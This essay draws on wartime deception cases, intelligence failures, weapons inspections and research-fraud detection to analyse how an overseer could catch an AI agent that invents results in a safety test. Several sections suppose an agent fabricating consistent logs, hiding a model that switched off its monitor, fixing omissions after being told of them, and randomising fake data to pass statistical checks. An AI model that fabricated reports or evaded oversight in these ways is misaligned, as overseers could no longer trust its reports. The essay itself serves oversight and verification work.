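Masterman's general explanation of why agents were so hard to discredit is more complicated. A mistake that was obvious to MI5 officers, who had the whole file, might go unnoticed at a German headquarters that saw one report at a time and sometimes did not know which agent had sent it. Headquarters then had no contradiction to explain away. The officer who had recruited the agent knew more, but that officer's prestige, and probably income, depended on the agent's reputation. The experiment may therefore have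 failed as much because of divided information and self-interest as because of rationalisation.

### The Englandspiel

Germany ran a similar deception, the Englandspiel, in the occupied Netherlands. It targeted the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain created in July 1940 to encourage resistance and sabotage. SOE parachuted in agents with radios and gave each operator a security check, a deliberate error to include in every message. Huub Lauwers, for instance, had to put a wrong letter at position 16, 32 or another multiple of 16. Captured operators were allowed to give up their codes and even transmit for the enemy, as long as they left out the check to warn London.

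According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, Lauwers landed in November 1941 and sent 17 messages with the check in place. The Germans arrested him on 6 March 1942, and Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr asked him to keep transmitting. Lauwers agreed, but pretended that his check was to write "stop" as "step" or "stip".

On 19 March Lauwers sent his first message under German direction and left out the real check. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, received SOE's messages at the time, and its staff noticed the omission and reported it. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, attributed the omission to poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or interference. He postponed the arrival of an agent but went ahead with a drop of supplies. A German reception party was waiting for the agent Nol Baatsen when he parachuted in on the night of 27 March.

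By a rough calculation, the missing check was a serious warning. Lauwers had included the check in all 17 of his earlier messages, so a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that he would omit it next time, if free, at 1 in 19. A captured operator following instructions would omit it every time, so the omission was about 19 times as likely if he had been captured as if he was free. If Blizard had thought there was a 5% chance that the Germans had Lauwers, he should have raised it to 50%.

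SOE had reasons to discount the checks. Weak transmitters garbled many messages, and a single wrong letter is easily lost. SOE relied mainly on the content of the messages, which seemed plausible. But its staff investigated each missing check separately and did not look for a pattern. By late July 1942, messages in the names of three operators had arrived without their checks. Even if a free operator's check failed to get through one time in five, three independent failures would happen only once in 125. Heuer describes the same weakness in intelligence analysts, who fit each new item into their existing view and rarely go back to consider all the items together.

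In May 1942 the Germans sent a message in the name of Han Jordaan, the second of the three. London replied by reminding him to use his security check. The Independent points out that such a reminder alerted the Germans to the checks, and Jordaan felt more or less forced to give up his. Britain had needed codebreakers to find out which reports Germany doubted, but Giskes got this kind of information directly from London.

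MI6 handled the same kind of evidence better. It broke off contact early in 1942 when Willem van der Reyden, one of its captured operators, left out his security check. It did so again in October when the Germans tried to use another captured MI6 radio.

Lauwers later said that he had also worked the word "caught" into his messages in pieces. Britain burned the telegrams after the war, so this rests on his word, although a later head of the Dutch section confirmed in August 1945 that messages had arrived without their checks. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, claimed to have noticed that the Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes, although agents in other countries made them. He suspected that German cryptographers were writing the messages, so he sent one operator a message too garbled for any ordinary agent to read, and the operator answered it. Marks reported his suspicion to SOE's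 leaders in January 1943, but they didn't act for months.

### Evidence from outside the radio

Giskes also created evidence that London could find outside the radio reports. In August 1942 Lauwers reported a failed attack by the resistance on a German radio station at Kootwijk. German troops had fired blanks there for a few minutes, and Dutch newspapers reported the attack the next day. London awarded a decoration to Thijs Taconis, an agent who had been in a German prison since March. A year later the Abwehr blew up an old barge in Rotterdam and reported that saboteurs had sunk a German ship. Giskes also let a few British pilots escape to Spain to make the deception more convincing. Comparing the radio reports with the newspapers would not have helped London, because the Germans could influence both.

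More radio channels didn't help London detect the deception either. By late October 1942, the Germans controlled all 12 channels used in the Englandspiel, and London took the agreement among their messages as a sign that a secret army was growing.

Giskes had more trouble when London asked the army's leaders to return and report in person. He announced that one had died in a gunfight in November 1942 and his successor in France in June 1943. London appointed a replacement each time. By the end of May 1943 none of the agents had come back, and Colonel de Bruijne, the Dutch officer who supplied recruits, refused to send any more.

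The later warnings were harder to miss. In June 1943 a smuggled message said that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists, but officials assumed that the rest of the organisation was intact. The air force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on the parachute flights, a loss rate of over 10% when 1% to 3% was normal. In September the Dutch section finally sent an agent without telling the network. This was the closest it came to an external check, but after a few weeks in the Netherlands the agent still had no clear picture of the situation.

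Two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped at the end of August 1943. Giskes radioed London that they were now working for the Germans. Their own account arrived from Switzerland in November and convinced de Bruijne, but not his British counterpart. When they reached London in February 1944, SOE arrested them. Giskes ended the deception on 1 April with a mocking message on all channels. In August 1943 the Germans had held 56 agents in one Dutch prison, 48 from SOE and 8 from MI6, and most of them did not survive the war.

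Some writers have suggested that Britain was never fooled and sacrificed the agents on purpose. TracesOfWar finds no evidence for this and calls it unlikely that Britain would have given up so many aircraft and crews for such a plan.

London was deceived partly because it had little independent news from the Netherlands, often more than a month old, so officials had no evidence against much of what Giskes invented. They also explained away the missing checks and missing agents, which did contradict his story. The economist Hugh van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would call this tunnel vision, and notes that other SOE sections also failed to recognise captured radios. In France, a similar German game lasted ten months even though captured agents often left out their checks.

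### How an overseer of AI is placed

Unlike the German commanders, who could not go to Kent and count the divisions, the overseer of the 500-trial safety test can have someone repeat part of the work on a machine the agent cannot reach. The prisoners in Normandy show why it matters which part is repeated. Suppose the agent honestly ran four kinds of task and invented the results for the fifth, where the model kept switching off its monitor. Repeating trials from the first four would confirm the report and make the overseer more confident in the invented part. Fifty trials drawn at random from the whole plan would include about ten of the fifth kind.

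London could question its agents only through Giskes. An overseer can instead start a fresh copy of the AI system that has never seen the folder, give it the original plan and compare its results with the report. The copy may share the first agent's faults or aims, so it is not a fully independent check, but it can't repeat an invented log that it has never read.

An overseer can also decide in advance which channels the agent may write to and what it may learn about the checks. If the overseer returns the folder with a note that the timestamps are missing, a dishonest agent can add them, just as the Germans added Jordaan's check. It would be safer to investigate the omission before mentioning it to the agent. Overseers can also wait before deciding, whereas German commanders had to station their divisions somewhere in the meantime.

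The AI has one large advantage over a wartime staff, in that it needs less labour to produce consistent detail. By Masterman's account, a single cooperative parachutist might need a case officer, a radio operator, two guards, an officer with a car and a housekeeper. The records on Garbo filled more than fifty volumes, and he worked six to eight hours a day on drafting, coding and planning. In 1943 Britain postponed inventing divisions because it lacked the signallers to imitate their radio traffic.

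Garbo's organisation sent about 2,400 letters and messages. If they averaged 200 words, an AI system writing 100 words a second could produce the same amount in 80 minutes, then check it for contradictions before anyone else saw it. A large and consistent set of records is therefore much weaker evidence of honest work than it was when people had to write every page. Evidence outside the agent's reach has not become easier to fake in the same way. Giskes needed explosives and a real barge to stage a sinking in Rotterdam, and an agent must get into the cloud provider's computers before it can forge the provider's bill.

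## What counts of historical cases show

Normandy and the Englandspiel are famous partly because the deceptions worked so well, so we can't use them to estimate how often targets see through deception. To estimate this, Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, collected 68 cases between 1914 and 1968 in which a war, campaign or major battle opened with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both. He counted a case as deception if the attacker intended to mislead, and as surprise if the victim failed to predict the attack, so either could occur without the other.

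According to Heuer's summary of the results, deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, 79% of the cases exploited something the target already believed, and every case had some warning of the attack.

The first figure is slightly higher than the one in Whaley's main table, where 49 of 56 strategic deceptions, or 87.5%, achieved surprise. The difference probably comes from Germany's plan to invade Britain in 1940, which Whaley splits into two cases, the real planning and a later hoax. The invasion never happened, so it could not surprise anyone, but Whaley counts both cases as successes in another table. That would bring the total to 51 of 56, or 91%.

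*Deception Maxims*, an April 1980 paper from the CIA's Office of Research and Development, used a larger set of cases that included smaller engagements. Surprise followed in 123 of the 131 engagements that involved deception. The paper also separated deception plans that fit the target's existing beliefs from those that did not.

| Deception plan | Engagements | Surprise | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
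| Fitted the target's beliefs | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Did not fit them | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| All | 131 | 123 | 94% |

The US Army's *FM 90-2*, a manual on battlefield deception, concludes that it is easier to maintain an enemy's belief than to change it. The table supports this, though the comparison depends on only eight failures, four in each group. If fit made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide about 2% of the time. But whoever classified the cases had to judge what the target had believed, probably knowing how the battle ended. If they had classed two of the four failures in the smaller group as fitting the target's beliefs, the rates would have been 95% and 89%. Even the plans that went against the target's beliefs usually achieved surprise, so an overseer with no strong expectations is not necessarily safe.

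### What the counts leave out

Whaley included a strategic case only if it involved surprise or deception. All 11 of his strategic cases without deception therefore involved surprise, and a naive reader could conclude that attackers did better without deception. Measuring how much deception helps also requires the attacks that used no deception and surprised nobody. Whaley found 53 such attacks, but he warns that his data badly under-represent them and that tables like his cannot prove causation.

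Whaley's method of searching also favoured successes. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he explains that whenever a source reported surprise, he looked closely for even faint hints of deception. Only six cases were already labelled as deceptions when he found them. This is a good way to find successful deceptions that historians have missed, but it gives no similar reason to look for failed ones. If a commander ignored a planted rumour and was ready for the attack, historians may not have recorded the rumour. Nobody knows how many failures went unrecorded, but fifty would lower the success rate from 88% to 46%.

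Counting whole campaigns can hide failures too. In 1941 Germany tried to disguise its preparations against Russia as preparations to invade England. The US Army manual lists one part of this effort, Plan SHARK, among its examples of failed deception. SHARK was supposed to suggest that eight infantry divisions would land on the English coast, but the Germans had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats for it. The invasion of Russia still surprised Stalin, and Whaley counts it as a single case.

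The word "success" is also ambiguous. In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) distinguish three goals: the target believes something false, acts on it, and thereby benefits the deceiver. They think only the third should count as success. An overseer needs to know whether the target believed the falsehood. Surprise is a poor measure of this, because a commander may doubt the false story but remain too uncertain, or move too slowly, to meet the real attack.

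A target may also do what the deceiver wanted without believing the story. Whaley estimates that false Allied threats to Norway wasted about 24 German division-years, the equivalent of keeping one division idle for 24 years. But according to the US Army manual, Hitler kept the troops there because he considered Norway his "zone of destiny", and the Allies were wrong to take their presence as proof that the deception had worked.

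Whaley has somewhat better evidence that deception itself made a difference. He scored the intensity of surprise from 0 to 5 and of deception from 0 to 10. Surprise reached the top two levels in 12% of the 78 operations with deception scores of 1 to 4, and in 56% of the 16 with scores of 5 to 8. All of these operations involved deception, so the comparison avoids the problem with his selection rule. Unrecorded failures could still bias it, as could the fact that the same person assigned both scores.

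The finding that warnings were always present also needs a comparison. A historian who knows the date of an attack can usually find a report that predicted it, but there may have been just as many reports of attacks that never came. Whaley's data suggest why commanders ignored accurate warnings. Attackers achieved surprise in 17 of the 20 operations that followed a false alarm, and in 85 of the 143 that did not. In at least five of the 17, some of the earlier warnings had been correct when the source sent them, but the attacker then postponed. About 44% of the operations he studied started late, so a well-placed spy who reported the planned date would often have seemed wrong.

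Early in 1942, Germany deceived British radar operators without using any spies. It jammed their radar at the same time every day until they got used to the interference and blamed the atmosphere. They then ignored the jamming while three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest.

### Ten captured war plans

Whaley's 114 strategic and tactical cases include ten occasions on which a commander obtained detailed documents about an enemy's plans. Five sets of documents were fabrications that the enemy had planted, and the other five were genuine plans that the enemy had lost.

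| Documents | Believed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 5 | 0 |
| Genuine | 1 | 4 |

One of the fabrications was a map that the British left in an armoured car for German troops to capture in North Africa in 1942. It showed how fast vehicles could cross each stretch of desert and falsely marked the way round the British position at Alam Halfa as hard going. The Germans attacked Alam Halfa directly, over ground that was in fact rough.

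The genuine plans included those for the German attack on Belgium in 1940. The US Army manual describes how a lost German aircraft landed near Malines with three officers carrying the attack plans, which they tried and failed to burn. It reports that the Belgian authorities thought the Germans could not have been so careless and took the plans for a deception.

The commanders believed all five fabricated sets of documents but only one of the five genuine sets, so they judged one set in ten correctly. Someone tossing a coin would have averaged five and would have done this badly only about 1% of the time. Gullibility alone does not explain the result, because the commanders were willing to doubt documents and rejected four genuine sets. In this small sample, a commander's belief was evidence that the documents were false, with a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1.

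A fabricator can choose contents the target will find plausible and a believable way to deliver them. People planning a real attack may choose it partly because the target considers it unlikely, and their plan may reach the target through an absurd accident. A person who asks only whether the documents look right will therefore tend to believe the fabrications over the genuine plans.

Besides being small, the sample of 114 probably omits cases in which a commander captured a genuine plan, believed it and prepared for the attack, because the result would have been neither surprise nor deception. Adding three such cases would raise the share of genuine plans that were believed from one in five to four in eight. Also, two of the four rejected plans, those for Belgium and France in 1940, concerned the same German offensive, so the two mistakes may not be independent. Whaley's selection rule doesn't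 affect the results for fabrications, but the histories may have left out planted documents that nobody believed.

### Heuer's explanation

Heuer attributes results like these to ordinary habits of judgement. Intelligence analysts start work on a problem when the evidence is scarce and ambiguous, and decision makers often want an answer within two or three days, so analysts rely heavily on what they already expect. In experiments, people who first saw a blurred image kept misperceiving it after it became clearer. People also anchor on early estimates and keep later ones too close to them. In one experiment, they did this even after the researchers had shown them the bias and urged them to overcome it.

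People weigh consistency too heavily, which can keep further evidence from correcting a first impression. They are more confident in a judgement based on a little consistent evidence than in one based on more evidence with some contradictions. Heuer compares this to seeing a coin land heads two or three times in a row and expecting more heads. A deceiver therefore needs to supply only a little evidence, as long as nothing credible contradicts it. In the 500-trial safety test, the overseer may feel surer after reading five clean files than fifty that include crashes and corrections, even if the fifty contain far more information.

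People also tend to treat a source as either reliable or worthless. If they think a report is 80% likely to be accurate, they tend to accept it and reason as though it were certain. If a conclusion requires five independent reports of this quality to be true, the probability that all five are true is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though each one seems safe to accept on its own.

Missing evidence is easy to overlook. In one experiment, researchers gave one group a full fault tree, a diagram of everything that can go wrong in a system, and gave another group an incomplete one. Even experts missed obvious gaps. Heuer advises analysts to ask what they would expect to see if the enemy were planning a certain attack, how likely they would be to see it, and what its absence implies.

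Finally, people can keep believing something after the evidence for it has been discredited. Researchers asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and gave them feedback that had nothing to do with their answers. Those told that they had done well still thought so after the researchers explained that the results had been decided beforehand. Heuer suspects this happens because people invent reasons for a result, and those reasons still seem plausible after they learn the result was false. An overseer who learns that an agent invented a log may likewise continue to believe the conclusion it supported.

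Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Heuer repeated several of the experiments informally with intelligence analysts in training courses, but he admits it is hard to show that a particular bias caused a given historical mistake. He says Whaley's figures confirm the psychological findings, but the figures would look much the same if deceivers simply preferred easy stories to difficult ones. The CIA's comparison of plans that fitted the target's beliefs with plans that did not supports the findings more directly.

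### Why more suspicion may not help

Heuer argues that telling people to be more suspicious can make them easier to deceive. A suspicious analyst trusts all the evidence less, and so relies more on what they already believed. If the deceiver has built the false story around those beliefs, the true evidence seems out of place, and the analyst dismisses it as the deception.

Suppose the overseer of the safety test expects the model to pass. The folder contains 500 orderly log entries and one stray error file, which records that the monitor was switched off during a trial the log lists as clean. If a colleague warns that something in the folder may be false, the overseer may well suspect the error file, because the log entries are all consistent with each other.

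Heuer's argument is about general suspicion, which gives no guidance on what to doubt. Someone who considers deception for the first time may still notice evidence they had overlooked. Heuer offers no experiment that tests this argument directly, but the four genuine war plans are what one would expect if he is right.

Experience with deception doesn't seem to protect people much either. Whaley found that deceivers nearly always succeeded, however skilled their victims were at deception themselves. The British were perhaps the best deceivers of the Second World War, yet they believed in Germany's invasion plan for more than a year after Hitler had dropped it. Whaley estimates that this kept about 25 divisions in England for 18 months.

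A deceiver can even exploit a target's scepticism. According to the US Army manual, successful deceptions often require the target to work to obtain or interpret the evidence. The Germans had to capture the map of Alam Halfa and work out what it implied for their route. An overseer who pieces together a reassuring result from raw logs may likewise trust it more than a summary, even though the agent could have written both the logs and the summary.

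Suspicion also causes false alarms. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack, but the visit was genuine. Heuer suspects that such mistakes are common and that historians study them less often than successful deceptions.

Heuer suggests that analysts write down several explanations and ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between them. He later developed this idea into the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). When intelligence staff identify a dummy tank or a false camp, they normally remove it from their maps. Whaley recommends plotting the fakes on a separate map, because the pattern may show what the enemy wants the staff to believe. An overseer who found one invented log entry could similarly record every invented entry and the kind of task it came from. If they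 all came from one kind of task, the overseer would repeat that kind of task on another machine first.

### Yuri Nosenko

Heuer warns that an analyst who assumes deception can make almost any evidence fit it. His example is Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, who first contacted the CIA in 1962 and defected in early 1964. Nosenko said he had seen the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before he shot President Kennedy, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. This account was convenient for Moscow, and an earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had predicted that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him.

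The suspicion was reasonable at first. Nosenko gave inconsistent accounts of his career, and he later admitted exaggerating his rank and inventing a telegram recalling him to Moscow. The CIA confined him for more than three years and interrogated him repeatedly, but he never confessed to being a plant.

Nosenko gave the CIA accurate leads to Soviet spies and to microphones hidden in the American embassy in Moscow, but these did not persuade the officers who thought he was a plant. They held his false statements against him and argued that the KGB had given away secrets it expected to lose anyway, in order to make him credible. When another Soviet source supported part of his story, they began to suspect that source too.

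Under probability theory, a false lead and a true lead can't both be evidence that a defector is a plant. If a false lead should raise the probability, a true lead must lower it, at least a little. Someone who thinks a plant would give true leads just as often as a genuine defector should leave the estimate unchanged. The same applies to an overseer who treats an untidy folder as a sign of fabrication and a tidy one as a sign of skilled fabrication. Either may be suspicious in a particular case, but not both.

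The CIA's Office of Security reviewed the case and concluded in 1968 that Nosenko was genuine, and the agency later employed him as a consultant. Heuer reached the same conclusion in a 1987 study published inside the CIA. One of his tests was whether revealing Nosenko's secrets harmed the KGB more than it could have hoped to benefit from a deception. This is a better test than whether the secrets were true, because the KGB might have let a false defector reveal true secrets, but not ones that it expected to do it more harm than good. Tennent Bagley, one of the CIA officers who handled Nosenko, never accepted that he was genuine.

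### Curveball

The opposite mistake helped make the case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and said that Iraq was building mobile laboratories to make biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out about 100 reports based on them. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball, and their intelligence officers could not interview him before the war.

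The 100 detailed reports all came from one man, so together they were little stronger than a single report, though they could look like a growing body of evidence to an analyst who received them over many months. In 2005, the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found that the American judgement about mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on this one man. A few other sources seemed to support the judgement, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in 2002, and its warning did not reach the people who kept using that source's claims.

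Analysts had one piece of evidence that al-Janabi could not control. Satellite photographs of the site he had described showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks used. According to the commission, analysts supposed that the wall was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to deceive American satellites, so they doubted the photographs instead of al-Janabi. United Nations inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and found the wall but no sign of biological weapons. In 2011 al-Janabi told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

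## How fabricated evidence has been caught

Analysts could have exposed al-Janabi if they had believed the satellite photographs. Investigators have caught other deceivers with evidence the deceivers could not alter. Some people who study deception think a good enough investigator could in principle catch every deceiver.

### The case for optimism

The physicist R. V. Jones advised the Royal Air Force during the Second World War. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, he described intelligence and deception as a contest over channels. In his account, an observer opens as many channels as possible and hopes that the opponent will fail to block some of them. The opponent sends false signals, preferably consistent ones, through as many as it can. Jones advised observers to add channels and to get more detail from each, because a false signal may differ from a genuine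 one in its finer details.

He had developed the idea from practical jokes, especially telephone hoaxes. A telephone hoaxer only has to imitate a voice, but one at the front door would also need the right face and clothes.

The CIA's 1980 paper on deception maxims states this idea as Jones's Lemma, with a qualification. Deception becomes harder as the target gains channels, but within limits, the more channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the story. An overseer should therefore count only the channels the deceiver does not control. This rule would have excluded all 12 of London's radio channels in the Englandspiel.

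Good channels also help people confirm that suspected evidence is genuine. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff wondered whether the V-1 flying bomb was a German hoax meant to distract Britain from preparing the Normandy landings. They agreed to help only if someone they chose could see all the details of Jones's work. They sent the mathematician H. P. Robertson, who was convinced by the evidence within an hour.

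Barton Whaley, who studied surprise attacks, proposed that every deception creates at least two incongruities, because a deceiver has to hide something real and show something false, and can do neither perfectly. Suppose a general disguises tanks as lorries, moves them along the front and puts canvas dummies in their place. The dummies leave no tracks, and the disguised tanks leave tracks too deep for lorries. Whaley and Jeffrey Busby later studied 46 kinds of professional detective and concluded that deception can always be detected in theory and often in practice. All but one of the 46 used the same general procedures, and the best detections seemed to depend on intuition as well as logic.

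This conclusion has the opposite bias to Whaley's count of surprise attacks, which probably left out deceptions that failed. A study of detectives leaves out deceptions that worked. An art expert, for example, can explain how she recognised a forgery, but can't describe the forgeries she still believes are genuine. The rule is also hard to refute, because if nobody finds an incongruity, its defenders can reply that nobody looked in the right place.

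Genuine evidence can also look out of place. Jones recalled that Britain's chemical warfare experts dismissed accurate reports that Germany had a nerve gas, probably because they had never worked with the materials. He came to treat experts as one more channel of evidence, which is usually reliable but needs checking when it contradicts the others.

The rule is most convincing for physical objects, since a dummy tank must differ from a real one somewhere. But an invented log of the 500 trials could contain exactly the characters that actually running them would have produced, and then no examination of the file could reveal the fabrication. There would still be incongruities elsewhere, such as a processor that sat idle when it should have been busy, but they help the overseer only if something outside the agent's control recorded them.

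### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first list of nuclear materials. The country declared about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, and said its scientists had extracted it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how laboratory samples contradicted this account.

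Inspectors wiped the insides of the sealed cabinets where workers had handled freshly purified plutonium. Half of one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Purification removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was purified. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays within one year, 9% within two and 14% within three. If there had been only one operation, every sample should have given the same date, but the samples suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

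The inspectors also compared the purified plutonium with the traces left in the waste. If both came from the same fuel rods, they should have contained the same proportions of each plutonium isotope, but the share of plutonium-240 differed. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the two to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch meant that there had to be both plutonium and waste that had not been declared.

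North Korea had supplied both materials, so it had considerable control over this channel. It could choose which samples to show the inspectors, but it couldn't easily change the samples' isotopes. The inspectors learned more from the samples than North Korea had apparently expected, which is what Jones meant by getting more detail from a channel.

Blix told the Security Council that mistakes in such declarations are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. The discrepancies in North Korea's declaration remained after months of discussion. North Korea said that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for those in the cabinets.

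American satellite photographs gave the inspectors evidence that North Korea could not alter. In September 1992 IAEA officials visited a building that appeared to have one storey. Older photographs, taken before someone piled earth around the lower storey, showed two. At another site, which had the layout of a nuclear waste store, workers had covered the ground with earth and planted trees. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that extracting each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Extracting six kilograms, which Albright thought might be enough for one weapon, would produce about 1,200 cubic metres of waste to hide.

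North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either site. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) therefore recorded that North Korea was violating its agreement, but could not rule out either grams or kilograms of undeclared plutonium. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) recounts that North Korea unloaded the reactor in 1994 so quickly and haphazardly that nobody could reconstruct the history of its fuel.

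North Korea's plutonium production history is still uncertain. In *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025) simulated what inspectors might learn if they could sample the reprocessing waste today. They gave their model a false range for how much energy the fuel had produced. The model's estimates clustered at the end of the range nearest the true value, which would warn inspectors that the declared range was wrong and indicate whether it was too high or too low. This is encouraging, but the waste was simulated, and inspectors would still need North Korea to give them access to the waste tanks.

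### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq insisted that it had done only limited research on biological weapons. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to draw up a material balance of Iraq's equipment and growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. In a material balance, the amount that came in must equal the total used, destroyed or left over.

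UNSCOM could not rely on Iraq to say how much of the medium it had imported, so in December it wrote to other governments. The news agency JTA reports that Israel supplied copies of documents showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq 10 tons. Iraq claimed that the medium was for diagnosing hospital patients. According to FAS, one Iraqi purchasing agency imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988 alone, while Iraq declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the imports would have lasted at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five.

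Other details of the purchase didn't fit hospital use either. The agency had imported only a few of the types of medium that hospitals need, and not the ones they use most. The Middle East Policy Council notes that the medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms instead of the usual packages of 100 to 500 grams. Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake.

Inspectors found 22 tonnes of the growth medium still in storage. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* records Iraq's claim that hospitals had used about 20 tonnes more. At 200 kilograms a year, hospitals would have used only 1.4 tonnes between 1988 and 1994. Wright (1995) reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that when inspectors asked to see the missing medium or its paperwork, Iraq said both were lost in the uprisings of 1991.

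Iraq's story about hospitals thus contradicted its own hospital figures. But the contradiction was useful only once the inspectors knew how much Iraq had bought. If Iraq had been the only source of information about its imports, it could have declared a tonne and a half and produced consistent accounts.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in early August in a disclosure it called full, final and complete. A few days later Hussein Kamel, a general who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. On 17 August Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with the agents. The purchase records had shown that Iraq probably grew bacteria in bulk, but they couldn't show what Iraq had done with them.

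The missile accounts deceived inspectors more successfully. In April 1995, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reported that UNSCOM had accounted for all 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported. Iraq said it had destroyed 89 missiles without inspectors present. The United Nations' October *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reported that UNSCOM had since learned Iraq had destroyed only 83. Iraq had added six to the count to hide that it was making engines for such missiles.

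The missile accounts seem to have balanced partly because Iraq could choose the figure for destruction. The inspectors had good records of Iraq's imports, but those covered only one side of the balance. For biological weapons, they had no firm basis for either side in the end, and in 1999 the United Nations reported that UNSCOM still could not present a material balance.

### Numbers that were too regular

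Statistical analysis can expose fabricated research data even when nothing contradicts them. In *Just Post It* (2013), the psychologist Uri Simonsohn described how he caught two other psychologists, Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters, by analysing the numbers in their papers.

Sanna's experiments compared groups of people who had received different treatments. The group averages were far apart, as his theory predicted, but the standard deviations, which measure how much people within a group differ from one another, were almost identical. In real data, standard deviations vary by chance. Suppose the true standard deviation is 25 points and each group has 15 people. Each group's standard deviation will typically be off by about 5 points, and those of three groups will all fall within one point of each other in only about one in 80 experiments. The chance of this happening in three separate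 experiments is about one in half a million.

In Smeesters's work, the averages were too similar among groups that his theory predicted would behave alike. Simonsohn ran simulations to see how often chance would produce such close agreement. He also looked at papers by other researchers who had used similar methods, to check for an innocent explanation.

He then obtained some of Smeesters's raw data, including the prices people had supposedly said they would pay for a T-shirt. People usually give round numbers when asked for a price, so multiples of five should have been common. In Smeesters's data they appeared about as often as they would by chance. Smeesters admitted leaving out some participants but denied inventing data. Both men resigned, and journals retracted papers by both.

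A similar check could catch a careless agent in the safety test. Suppose 10% of trials normally time out, and the log shows exactly 10 timeouts in each of the five groups of 100. Real trials would produce that result about once in 25,000 runs of the test. People are bad at imitating chance, but the agent could do it with one line of code that decides at random whether each invented trial times out.

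### A survey that never took place

Michael LaCour, a graduate student in political science, used real data to make his fabrication more realistic. In 2014 he and Donald Green, an established professor, reported in *Science* that a single conversation with a gay canvasser could change people's views on same-sex marriage for months. Their evidence was a survey that had supposedly questioned the same people repeatedly, and Green had not collected the data.

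David Broockman and Joshua Kalla wanted to do a similar study, but far fewer people answered their pilot survey than LaCour had reported. They contacted the survey firm LaCour said he had used. The firm did not recognise the project and said it could not do parts of what he had described.

With Peter Aronow, they also compared LaCour's data with a national survey from 2012. LaCour's respondents had rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100, and their first answers had almost the same distribution as the answers in the 2012 survey. Their later answers looked like the first ones with small random changes added. Real respondents sometimes change their answers a great deal, but none of LaCour's did. Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, which it did in May 2015. LaCour admitted making false statements about his funding and about payments to respondents, but stood by the findings.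 He said he had deleted the original data to protect people's privacy.

LaCour copied real survey answers, so his data had the natural irregularities that Smeesters's data lacked, but others could match it to its source. He could have avoided this by mixing several surveys or copying one that nobody else had, and AI can now generate a new dataset on request. None of these methods would have changed what the firm told Broockman and Kalla. Asking the firm was an easy external check, but it seems that nobody did so until Broockman and Kalla tried to repeat the work.

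LaCour's main claim turned out to be at least partly right. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla published a real experiment in Miami, in which conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers did not have to be transgender to have this effect, whereas LaCour had reported lasting effects only from gay canvassers. Likewise, an overseer who discovers that a log is invented should discard it, but the discovery doesn't show that the model would have failed the test.

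### Which clues a careful forger could remove

| Case | Decisive clue | Type | What a more careful forger could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | Dates and isotopes in the samples | Internal contradiction that only a laboratory could find | Replace the cabinets and show only matching plutonium and waste |
| Iraq's growth medium | Foreign sales records | External check | Buy suitable types in small packages over many years |
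| Sanna and Smeesters | Figures that were too similar | Excessive regularity | Generate the data with realistic random variation |
| LaCour's survey | The survey firm's denial | External check | Very little, short of getting the firm to lie |

The match with the older survey was also strong evidence against LaCour, but it depended on which data he used, whereas the firm's denial would have exposed any dataset he invented.

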